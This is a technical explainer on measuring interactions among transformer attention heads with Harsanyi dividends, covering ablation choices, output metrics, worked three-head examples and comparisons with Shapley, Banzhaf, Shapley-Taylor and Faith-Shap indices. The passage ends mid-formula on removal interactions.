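# Measuring interactions among attention heads with Harsanyi dividends

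## Attention heads and the problem of joint contribution

The Harsanyi dividend comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups of players can achieve together. It assigns each group the part of the outcome that appears only when all its members are present. The economist John Harsanyi used it in 1963 to generalise an older rule for dividing a common gain. Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, applied it to attention heads, the parallel units that move information between words in a language model. They reported that a few groups of heads have a large positive dividend, most have a dividend near zero, and some have a negative one. They interpreted positive values as cooperation and negative values as implicit competition. Whether the values support these interpretations depends partly on what a head does, and on how an experimenter removes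 it and measures the resulting damage.

### What a head computes

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector at each position, and interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the last position into one score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

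The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps in one head's computation. Learned matrices turn the residual stream at each position into three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The head takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at that position and every earlier one, and a softmax turns the results into positive attention weights that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights, and an output matrix maps the average back to the width of the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head takes information from, while the values and output matrix determine what information it passes on.

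Textbooks usually present the last step of multi-head attention as one large matrix acting on the stacked results of all heads. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to applying a separate slice of the matrix to each head's result and adding the outputs. Heads in the same layer are therefore additive, meaning that two heads together write the sum of the vectors each writes alone.

Attention heads add their outputs to the residual stream, but their effects on the answer need not add up. Elhage and colleagues studied small models without MLPs and left normalisation out of their equations. In a full model, a head's output also passes through later MLPs and normalisation steps that rescale the whole vector, and it changes the queries, keys and values of later heads. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, illustrates this by adding a vector to the stream at one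 layer. The final stream is not the old sum plus that vector, because every later layer now computes something different. For example, two heads might each write a vector too weak to activate a neuron in the next MLP, while the two vectors together are strong enough.

*HydraHead* (2026) notes that large language models now mostly use grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design that *GQA* (2023) introduced. Heads in a key/value group have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. According to *RefineKV* (2026), Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer in 8 groups of four, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads per layer in 4 groups of seven.

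Qu and colleagues treat each group as a single player to reduce computation, because 8 players form 256 possible coalitions, while 32 form more than four billion. They write that this gives eight players per layer in the models they evaluated, but that cannot be right for all of them, since the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists four key/value heads for the 7B model. Grouping also makes it impossible to measure how the four or seven heads within a group change each other's effects.

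### Switching a head off

To learn what a head contributes, experimenters mask it (mostly called "ablating" in the literature) and run the model again. Masking replaces the head's output with another value, which can be chosen in several ways.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the present input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output from a run on another prompt. For example, if "The Louvre is in" supplies the replacement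 for "The Colosseum is in", the head's output loses its information about the Colosseum but keeps whatever the two prompts have in common.

Uniform attention makes the head's attention weights equal but leaves its values and output matrix unchanged. In the formula from *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a token at position i, counting from zero, attends to itself and each earlier token with weight 1/(i+1). Qu and colleagues get nearly the same result by multiplying the query-key products by 0.00001 before the softmax. A head masked this way still passes on the plain average of its value vectors, so "absent" in their experiments means only that the head can no longer select among tokens.

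The choice of replacement may matter little for crude effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) masked the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell by about 41 with zeros and about 36 with means, compared with about 6 for five random heads. But an interaction is a difference between such effects, so two methods can agree on the large drops and still disagree on the small difference between them. Qu and colleagues also compared uniform attention with zeros and found accuracies within 0.35 percentage points of each other on six benchmarks. They measured those accuracies on models already adjusted using the dividends, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the dividends themselves agree.

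A programming error can distort ablation results far more than the choice of replacement value. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines a natural-looking way to zero a head by blanking its channels in the attention module's output. The output matrix has already mixed the heads by then, so this removes part of every head's contribution. On a copying task, the scores had almost no correlation with those from a correct implementation (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

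### Scoring the output

The other choice is what to measure once the heads are turned off. Accuracy is the easiest measure to understand but also the coarsest. It stays the same until the top answer changes and then shifts all at once, so the whole effect can be attributed to whichever head happens to push the model over the threshold.

Probability changes smoothly but unevenly with the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a head that raises the correct answer's logit by 2 may add one percentage point or forty, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. It tracks the sums in the residual stream more closely, although it can also rise because a patch has lowered the wrong answer's logit. The choice of metric can change the results. In experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards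 Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found more of the effect at the last token of the subject when measuring probability than when measuring logit difference.

Qu and colleagues use the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer. They report that accuracy and raw logits distinguished poorly between coalitions. If only two answers are possible, the log-odds equal the logit difference. With more answers, the log-odds compare the probability of the correct answer with the combined probability of all the others.

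Whether two heads appear to interact depends on the scale used to measure the output. If each head adds 2 to the log-odds whatever the other does, they do not interact on that scale. When the log-odds start at −4, a probability of about 2%, one head raises the probability to 12% and both raise it to 50%. The joint gain is 48 percentage points, while the separate gains sum to 20, so the heads look complementary when measured in probability. When the log-odds start at 0, one head raises the probability from 50% to 88% and both raise it to 98%. The joint gain is again 48 points, but the separate gains sum to 76, so the same heads look redundant.

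### Scores for one head at a time

Two 2019 studies, both on models that would now be considered small, made masking a standard tool. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) masked heads in a translation model with zeros, one at a time. Masking changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder's self-attention, and for half of those it improved quality. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from another translation model and lost 0.15 points of BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality. They used learned gates to remove heads while continuing to train the encoder, so the remaining heads could adjust. Their result therefore shows how many heads a model needs after further training, rather than what each head does in the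 original model.

Michel and colleagues also removed heads jointly, least important first, without retraining. Although most heads were dispensable one at a time, the team could remove only about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT, a language model with 144 heads, before performance fell sharply.

Suppose only two heads, A and B, affect an answer, and the score is the answer's log-odds minus its log-odds with both heads masked.

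| Active heads | Score if A and B are interchangeable | Score if both are required |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 4 | 0 |
| B only | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 |

If heads A and B are interchangeable, masking either one alone changes nothing, but masking both removes all 4 units. Scoring one head at a time would therefore suggest that neither contributes. If both heads are required, masking either one removes all 4 units, so their separate scores sum to 8 even though the pair contributes only 4. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first pattern an OR gate and the second an AND gate. They add that the direction of the experiment determines which pattern it can detect. Removing components one at a time from a working run misses both inputs of an OR gate, while restoring them one at a time in a broken run misses both inputs of an AND gate.

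Real models show patterns similar to those in both columns. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what came after it. Masking the five clearest induction heads in each model removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's gain from repeated text. The lowest figures came from the two larger GPT-2 models, and the paper concludes that other heads compensate in those models. In four models where the five heads did matter on their own, the damage from masking them plus the damage from masking the rest of their cluster was well above the damage from masking the whole cluster, as in the right-hand column.

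A substitute may even become active only after the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found that masking one attention layer can make another layer compensate, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for many individual heads in later layers, though the repair was incomplete. A head that takes over in this way is called a backup head.

When no single head changes a model's answer, the heads are not necessarily redundant. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models given images that contradict what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, masking a set of 21 heads flipped many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases masking any one head alone did not. The paper calls this redundancy, but masking single heads still shrank the margin between the answers by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Twenty-one purely additive heads with small effects would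 produce the same pattern, because an answer flips only when their combined effect exceeds the margin.

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that a head's role depends on the other heads. Nam and colleagues multiplied the output of every head in four Llama 3 models by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1, and tuned all the gates together to keep the model's predictions good. They did this once with a slight pressure towards open gates and once towards closed ones. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and interfering if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. Over ten runs with different random seeds, 84% of heads counted as one or the other at least once. The share of heads that were facilitating in every run was at most 1.5% on syntax tasks and between 18% and 38% on mathematics. Nam and colleagues conclude that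 the models contain several sets of heads, with little overlap, each sufficient for the task. Some of the variation between runs may come from the fitting procedure, but a single fixed score for each head could not describe several alternative sets.

### Heads as players

Unlike a list of single-head scores, the toy table has a number for every combination of heads. Cooperative game theory also starts with a number for every combination. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v that assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty set.

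When the game is applied to attention heads, the players are the heads under study, or the key/value groups. A coalition S is the set of players left active while the experimenter masks the others, and v(S) is the model's score in that state. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) had already set up such a game for multilingual models, with a gate of 0 or 1 for each head and the task score, minus the score with all heads removed, as the value. Qu and colleagues describe themselves as the first to model heads as a cooperative game with several players and to study them with the Harsanyi dividend. Their use of the dividend is the new part. The earlier work used the game to calculate a Shapley value for each head, which is that head's share of the total, whereas the dividend gives each group of heads its own value.

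Changing the masking method, the output measure or the prompts changes the value function v, and may change the dividends. The heads outside the game also affect v. If the players are the heads of one layer, every other layer stays active and can compensate for the masked heads.

In the cooperative game, the experimenter switches heads on and off and records the score. The game is a way to account for that score, and it doesn't assume that heads have objectives or make choices. *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game* (2026) goes further. It models heads as strategic agents, each with its own objective, and proposes that their failure to coordinate is one source of false statements by language models. That is a theory about how training shapes heads, and it needs separate evidence.

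## How the Harsanyi dividend is calculated

Harsanyi introduced the dividend in 1959 as part of a theory of bargaining. His model gives the same division of a group's joint earnings as the Shapley value, a rule Lloyd Shapley had published in 1953, but derives it differently. *The grand dividends value* (Besner, 2022) describes the model's central assumption that every player belongs at the same time to every possible coalition that contains it. Each coalition guarantees its members a payment, the dividend, on top of what their other coalitions pay. If every coalition splits its dividend equally, each player receives its Shapley value. Harsanyi's 1963 generalisation covers games in which players cannot freely transfer gains to one another.

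The mathematics of the dividend was already in Shapley's 1953 paper, as Dehez explains in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (2015). Shapley used unanimity games, which have a value of 1 when every member of a chosen group is present and 0 otherwise. He showed that any game can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games, with only one possible set of weights. Harsanyi interpreted the weight on each group as the dividend that the group distributes.

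For attention heads, the dividend is an amount added to a score rather than a payment. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) had already applied it this way to the words of an input in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*. For example, in the sentence "sit down and take it easy", the words "take it easy" together add an amount to the network's output that disappears if any one of them is masked.

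### The formula

Let w(S) be the dividend of a coalition S and v(S) its score. The score of every coalition must equal the sum of the dividends of all its subsets, including the empty set.

v(S) = Σ w(T), summed over every subset T of S

This condition is enough to calculate all the dividends, starting from the smallest group. The empty group contains only itself, so w(∅) = v(∅), the score with all the heads masked. A single head A has whatever the empty group leaves over, w(A) = v(A) − v(∅). A pair has whatever remains after subtracting the dividends of the empty group and of its two members:

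w(AB) = v(AB) − w(A) − w(B) − w(∅) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

For three heads, the same subtraction gives

w(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅)

The signs alternate with the size of the coalition. In general,

w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

where |S| is the number of heads in S. Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform of v, and recovering one of the two lists from the other is Möbius inversion. To see why it works, replace each v(T) in the last formula with the sum of the dividends inside T. The dividend of some smaller group R then appears once for every T that contains R and lies within S. Half of those appearances have a plus sign and half a minus sign, so they cancel. Only w(S) itself appears once and survives.

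Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, call v(T∪AB) − v(T∪A) − v(T∪B) + v(T) a discrete derivative. It measures how much turning on A changes the effect of turning on B when the heads in T, which this report calls the context, are already active. The dividend of a pair is its discrete derivative in the empty context, where every other head under study is masked.

The term v(∅) is easy to leave out by mistake. In their introduction, Qu and colleagues describe the dividend of two heads as p3 − p1 − p2, where p1 and p2 are the gains with one head active and p3 is the gain with both. This is correct if "gain" means the improvement over the fully masked state. If p1, p2 and p3 are the log-odds themselves, v(∅) has to be added, because a model with its heads masked does not usually have log-odds of zero. Suppose the log-odds are −3 with both heads masked, −2 with either one active and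 −1.8 with both. The full formula gives −1.8 + 2 + 2 − 3 = −0.8, but leaving out v(∅) gives +2.2, which has the wrong sign.

Qu and colleagues' general definition sums over every subset, including the empty one. Their version for attention heads presumably contains a misprint, since it repeats the value of the whole coalition in every term. Taken literally, it would give zero for every group.

### An example with three heads

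Suppose a layer has three heads, A, B and C. The score v is the log-odds of the correct answer minus the log-odds with all three masked, so v(∅) = 0.

| Active heads | Score v | Dividend w | Calculation of the dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 |
| A, B | 1.2 | −0.8 | 1.2 − 1 − 1 + 0 |
| A, C | 2 | 1 | 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 |
| B, C | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 |
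| A, B, C | 2.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 − 1.2 − 2 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 0 |

A and B each add 1 on their own but only 1.2 together, so their pair has a dividend of −0.8. C adds nothing on its own but adds 1 when A is active, so the pair AC has a dividend of +1. The dividends add up to 2.8, the score with all three heads active. The score in any other row is the sum of the dividends for its active heads and their combinations, so the score for A and B is 1 + 1 − 0.8 = 1.2.

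The divident of all three heads is 0.6 because the actual score is 2.8, while the dividends of the single heads and pairs sum to 2.2. This dividend is also the amount by which activating any one of the heads raises the interaction of the other two, as measured by their discrete derivative. For A and B, the derivative rises from −0.8 with C masked to 2.8 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −0.2 with C active. For A and C, it rises from 1 to 1.6 when B becomes active, and for B and C, from 0 to 0.6 when A does.

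Head C adds nothing unless A is active, since it adds 0 on its own and 0 to B. In Dehez's terms, A is necessary for C. By a lemma he takes from van den Brink and colleagues, every group that contains C but not A therefore has a dividend of zero. Here those groups are C and BC. A head that only processes what an earlier head has written should produce this pattern, provided the masking removes the earlier head's information and no other head supplies it.

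### From dividends to Shapley values

The Shapley value of a head is its equal share of every dividend it takes part in. A gets its own dividend of 1, half of the −0.8 it shares with B, half of the 1 it shares with C, and a third of the 0.6 that belongs to all three:

- A: 1 − 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.3
- B: 1 − 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8
- C: 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7

These also add up to 2.8. The more familiar way to calculate the Shapley value, which is to turn the heads on one at a time and average how much each one adds over all possible orders, gives the same numbers. C adds 1.6 in the two orders where it comes last, 1 in the order A, C, B, and 0 in the other three, so its average is 4.2/6 = 0.7.

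The Shapley values combine each head's individual effect with its share of the interactions, which the dividends list separately. B and C have similar Shapley values, 0.8 and 0.7, although most of B's value comes from its individual effect and all of C's comes from interactions. Many games have the same three Shapley values, including one in which the heads contribute 1.3, 0.8 and 0.7 without interacting, but only one game has this full list of dividends.

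### What the axioms require

Game theorists usually justify an index by the conditions, called axioms, that it satisfies. Qu and colleagues list four for the dividend (efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry) and write that these ensure their interpretations are trustworthy. Ren and colleagues add anonymity, the recursive axiom and interaction distribution.

Efficiency is the most important property for measuring heads. It requires the dividends of all non-empty groups to add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all the heads under study. This is the difference in v between the layer with its heads active and the layer with them masked. If the log-odds are −3 with the heads masked and 1 with them active, the dividends sum to 4. Individual dividends can still be much larger than the total, because positive and negative ones cancel.

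Harsanyi dividends are linear in the value function, so adding two value functions adds their dividends, and multiplying a value function by a constant multiplies its dividends by the same constant. Averaging the dividends across prompts therefore gives the same result as averaging the scores first and then calculating the dividends. The average can hide interactions that have opposite signs on different prompts. For example, a pair of heads with a dividend of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half has an average dividend of 0. Converting log-odds to probabilities is not a linear change, so it can create or remove an interaction.

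The dummy axiom concerns a head that never changes the score, whichever other heads are active. Every group containing that head has a dividend of zero. Dehez notes that, conversely, if all those dividends are zero, the head never changes the score. In the example, C is not a dummy, even though its own dividend is zero.

Symmetry means that if two heads add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, swapping one for the other in a group leaves the group's dividend unchanged. A and B both score 1 alone, but they are not symmetric, because C adds 1 to A and nothing to B. Anonymity is a closely related property, which means that relabelling the heads relabels the dividends without changing their values.

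The recursive axiom determines the value for a larger group from the values for smaller ones, by comparing the game with one head always active to the game with that head always masked. The comparisons that gave 0.6 for the three heads are an example of this. Under the interaction distribution axiom, if a game's output is nonzero only when a whole group is present, no smaller group inside it gets any credit.

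### What uniqueness guarantees

*INTER* (2025), which presents a method for reducing false statements by models that process images and text, states that the effects of interactions can be "uniquely measured" by the dividend. This is true in the narrow sense that, once v is fixed, only one list of numbers reproduces the score of every coalition as the sum of the numbers for the groups inside it. With eight players, that condition gives 256 equations for 256 unknowns, which always have exactly one solution.

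But the condition is a choice, and other indices describe the same scores differently. Tsai and colleagues point out that linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency single out the Shapley value when the index scores only individual players, but don't determine a unique index when it also scores groups. Researchers restore uniqueness by adding a further requirement, and different requirements lead to different indices. The definitions collected in *SHAP-IQ* (2023) include the Shapley interaction index, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap, each of which is the unique index for a different list of conditions.

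The sign of the result can depend on how a coalition is understood. Besner considers companies that pool patents, where forming a larger group prevents the smaller ones inside it from forming. He defines a "grand dividend" as the worth of a group minus the worths of all its subgroups with one fewer member. For the three heads this gives 2.8 − 1.2 − 2 − 1 = −1.4, compared with a Harsanyi dividend of +0.6. Harsanyi's version seems more natural for heads because A and B go on working when C becomes active, but this argument depends on how transformers work and doesn't follow from the axioms.

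Uniqueness also doesn't show that the dividends correspond to anything the network does. Ren and colleagues prove that the dividends reproduce a network's output on all 2^n ways of masking n input variables, and they describe this as faithfully encoding the network's inference logic. Their proof is the Möbius inversion given above, which would work equally well for 256 random numbers. Li and Zhang (2023) raise this problem themselves in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, writing that the dividend might be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the sum correct.

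Li and Zhang therefore tested for properties that the formula does not guarantee. They checked whether a few groups account for most of the output, whether the same groups recur in other inputs of the same category and in separately trained networks, and whether a group consistently pushes the output towards the same answer. In networks trained on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes, they found about 20 to 80 groups per input with a dividend above 5% of the largest one, and these groups generally passed the other tests. They also describe cases in which a network fails the tests. Their players were parts of the input, such as the front wheel and the light of a motorbike, so the results do not carry over to attention heads. The same tests could be applied to heads, and would give better evidence than the axioms do of whether a dividend is meaningful.

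### Other interaction indices

A pair's dividend depends only on what the two heads do when all the other heads under study are masked. In the example, B and C have a dividend of 0, but their discrete derivative is 0.6 when A is active. Most other indices average the discrete derivative over several contexts and differ mainly in how they weight those contexts.

The Shapley interaction index began as a measure for pairs, and Michel Grabisch extended it to larger groups in 1997, according to *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018). The index gives every context size the same total weight. A pair in a game of three heads has two contexts, one with the third head masked and one with it active, so each counts for half. The index for A and B is therefore the average of −0.8 and −0.2, which is −0.5. It is 1.3 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C.

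The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight. In a game with three heads, it equals the Shapley interaction index for pairs. In larger games, it gives most of the total weight to contexts with about half of the other heads active, because those contexts are the most numerous.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines an index for which the user chooses a maximum order k. For a group smaller than k, the index equals the Harsanyi dividend. For a group of size k, it equals the group's own dividend plus a share of the dividend of each larger group that contains it. To calculate the index for pairs at order 2, one turns the heads on in a random order, takes each pair's discrete derivative just before either member is turned on, and averages over all orders. This gives more weight to small contexts. With three heads, the empty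 context has a weight of 2/3 and the other context 1/3, which gives −0.6 for A and B, 1.2 for A and C, and 0.2 for B and C.

Faith-Shap, the index of Tsai and colleagues, is instead derived from the best approximation to all the scores that uses only groups up to the maximum order. The approximation must match v(∅) and v(N) exactly, and it minimises the weighted squared error on the other coalitions. At order 2 in the example, the single heads get 0.9, 0.9 and −0.1, and the pairs get −0.5, 1.3 and 0.3. The approximation differs from the score of every coalition of one or two heads by exactly 0.1. For pairs, Faith-Shap at order 2 is another average of discrete derivatives, with more weight on medium-sized contexts.

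*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures interactions with Fourier coefficients, each of which compares all 2^n coalitions. F(T) is the sum of the scores of coalitions with an even number of members of T active, minus the sum for those with an odd number, all divided by 2^n. For A and B, the even coalitions are the empty one, C, AB and ABC, whose scores add up to 4. The scores of the odd ones add up to 5, so F(AB) = (4 − 5)/8 = −0.125. Like the dividends, the full list of coefficients reproduces every score.

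Multiplying a group's Fourier coefficient by a constant gives its Banzhaf interaction. The constant is −2 for a single head, 4 for a pair and −8 for a group of three, so a head that raises the score on average has a negative Fourier coefficient. The conversion table in *ProxySPEX* uses −2 for groups of every size, which is correct only for single heads. For A and B, the table would give a Banzhaf interaction of +0.25, while the definition gives −0.5.

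| Group | Harsanyi dividend | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | Faith-Shap, order 2 | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.625 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.375 |
| C | 0 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.325 |
| AB | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| AC | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.325 |
| BC | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
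| ABC | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none | none | −0.075 |

The rows for pairs differ only because each index treats the three-head dividend of 0.6 differently. The Harsanyi dividend keeps it separate. Shapley-Taylor splits it equally among the three pairs, 0.2 each. The Shapley interaction index adds half of it to every pair, 0.9 in total, and so violates efficiency, with its seven values summing to 4.5 instead of the score of 2.8. The columns for the dividend, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap each sum to 2.8. If the maximum order is raised to three, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both equal the dividend.

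The indices differ more in how they weight contexts when a game has more players. The next table gives the weight, in percent, that each index puts on contexts of each size when scoring a pair in an eight-player game, the size that Qu and colleagues describe. The weights follow from the formulas in Tsai and colleagues.

| Other players active | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
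| Harsanyi dividend | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 25.0 | 21.4 | 17.9 | 14.3 | 10.7 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Shapley interaction | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 8.3 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 14.3 | 8.3 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1.6 | 9.4 | 23.4 | 31.3 | 23.4 | 9.4 | 1.6 |

The dividend of a pair includes no information about states with a third player active, such as the unmodified model, where all eight players are active. That information is in the dividends of larger groups.

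The sign of a pair's interaction can depend on the index used. Tsai and colleagues give an example with 11 people working on a task. Each person adds 1, each pair subtracts 0.1 through friction, and the task yields nothing unless at least two people take part. The Harsanyi dividend of any pair is 1.9, because one person alone achieves nothing and two achieve 1.9. Shapley-Taylor gives 0.1, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, Faith-Shap gives −0.091 and the Banzhaf interaction index gives about −0.11. The dividend reflects the need for a second person, while Faith-Shap and Banzhaf mostly reflect the friction in larger teams.

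Averaging over contexts can also hide an interaction completely. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a majority vote, where the score is 1 if at least two of three players are active and 0 otherwise. Any two players have a discrete derivative of 1 when the third is absent and −1 when it is present, so the Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair. The dividends are 1 for each pair and −2 for the group of three. They preserve the difference between the two contexts, but −2 is a strange value for a group whose total score is 1, and it arises only because the three pairs already contribute 3.

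Which index to use depends on the question. The dividend is the right choice for finding which groups of heads are enough to produce an effect when the rest of the layer is masked, and for separating interactions by order. The Banzhaf interaction index or Faith-Shap is better suited to measuring how two heads typically interact while others are active.

### The number of model runs

Computing all the dividends for n players requires a score for each of the 2^n coalitions, so it takes 256 runs of the model per prompt for eight players and about 4.3 billion for 32. At 100 runs per second, the eight-player game takes under three seconds and the 32-player game about 497 days, for one prompt and one layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so even with eight players per layer, computing the dividends for every layer takes 8,192 runs per prompt.

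Running the model takes nearly all the computation. Once the scores are known, a standard shortcut computes the dividends by going through the players one at a time and subtracting the score without that player from the score with it. For eight players, this takes 1,024 subtractions.

Dividends for small groups take far fewer runs. A pair's dividend needs only four scores, and the dividends of all the single heads and pairs in a layer of 32 heads need 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 runs. An exact Shapley or Banzhaf interaction for even one pair would need a run for each of the 4.3 billion subsets of heads. The dividend needs fewer because it measures the interaction within a group only when all other heads are masked. The drawback is that at least 30 of the 32 heads are masked in each of the 529 runs.

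Dhamdhere and colleagues mention two ways to reduce the computation their own index requires. One is to average over a random sample of orders. The other, which they used for text, is to select a few influential players with a faster method and calculate the interactions only among those. The second approach can miss players that matter only in combination, such as two heads that can each replace the other. Methods that estimate interactions among hundreds of heads from a limited number of coalitions need additional assumptions, such as that most interactions are close to zero.

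Treating a whole key/value group as one player, as Qu and colleagues do, takes less computation but changes what the dividend measures. Suppose A and C in the example share keys and values and become one player. The new player scores 2, B scores 1 and all three heads score 2.8, so the pair's dividend is 2.8 − 2 − 1 = −0.2. This is the sum of the dividends of AB, BC and ABC, or −0.8 + 0 + 0.6, so the positive dividend of ABC cancels most of the strong negative interaction between A and B. In Llama-3.1-8B, where each key/value group has four heads, the dividend of a pair of groups is the sum of 225 head-level dividends, one for every combination with at least one head from each group. A value near zero could mean that all 225 are small, or that large positive and negative ones cancel.

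## What the sign of an interaction does and does not show

Qu and colleagues interpret positive dividends as cooperation and negative ones as implicit competition. They suggest that this competition may help explain why language models struggle when facts in a prompt contradict their training, and why the models lose old abilities when trained further.

With all the other heads under study masked, a positive dividend for a pair of heads means that each head's effect on the score is higher when the other is active, and a negative one means that it is lower. Economists call goods that behave like this complements and substitutes, and sellers of substitutes usually compete. Both patterns have plausible causes in a transformer. Heimersheim and Nanda connect AND gates, which have positive dividends, with heads in series, where a later head depends on an earlier one. They connect OR gates, which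 have negative dividends, with parallel heads, such as redundant backups.

A pair's dividend does not measure whether the heads push towards the same answer or towards different ones, although "cooperation" and "competition" normally also imply one or the other.

### Four games with two heads

In each of these games, the score with both heads masked is 0.

| Relationship | A only | B only | Both | Dividend of AB |
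|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads are needed (AND) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Either head is enough (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| One head helps, one harms, and their effects add | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both heads harm, and either does all the damage | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The AND game fits the interpretation well, since neither head achieves anything without the other.

The dividend in the OR game has the opposite sign, but the heads do not conflict. Both push towards the correct answer, and neither lowers the score in any coalition. The dividend is negative only because the second head adds nothing once the first is present. Such heads might still compete in a different sense, during training. *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game* argues that a head receives no training signal about the harm of duplicating what another head already captures. The paper measures this harm for each pair of heads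 by multiplying how closely their output matrices align by how strongly their training signals correlate. Masking heads in a finished model measures neither, so a negative dividend is at most indirect evidence of competition during training.

In the third game, the heads do oppose each other: A raises the score by 2 and B lowers it by 1, regardless of the other head. Their pair dividend is 0 because these effects add. Only the single-head dividends, +2 and −1, show the opposition. A layer could therefore contain strongly opposing heads and still have no negative pair dividends.

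The fourth game multiplies every score in the OR game by −1, which also reverses the sign of the dividend. Either head alone does all the damage, so the pair gets a dividend of +1, the same as two heads that help only when both are present. Reversing the AND game gives −1 for two heads that cause an error only together. A positive dividend can therefore come from complementary heads that help or redundant heads that harm, and a negative one from redundant heads that help or complementary heads that harm.

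The single-head dividends resolve much of this ambiguity. When head A is active, adding head B lowers the score if w(AB) + w(B) is negative. In the OR game this sum is exactly 0, so adding B leaves the score unchanged. If A and B each scored 1 alone but only 0.5 together, the pair's dividend would be −1.5 and the sum −0.5. Each head would then raise the score alone but lower it when the other is active. "Competition" is a reasonable word for that, but a negative dividend for the pair does not by itself distinguish it from ordinary redundancy.

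With larger groups, a positive sign can mean either AND or OR. The joint dividend of three heads is +1 if all three are needed, and also +1 if any one of them is enough. In the second case, the single heads contribute 3 and the pairs −3, so the full group must contribute 1 to bring the total to 1. With eight interchangeable players, every group with an odd number of members has a dividend of +1 and every non-empty group with an even number has −1, so this one case of redundancy produces 128 positive and 127 negative dividends. Qu and colleagues plot the dividends of all the coalitions in a layer together, sorted by strength, so a positive value in their plots could come from a group of three interchangeable players.

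### Adding heads and removing them

The dividend starts from a layer with every head under study masked, while many interpretability experiments start from the intact model. The removal interaction of two heads is the damage from masking both, minus the damage from masking each one alone. For a group S within the full set N of heads under study, the general formula is

R(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N∖T), summed over every subset T of S

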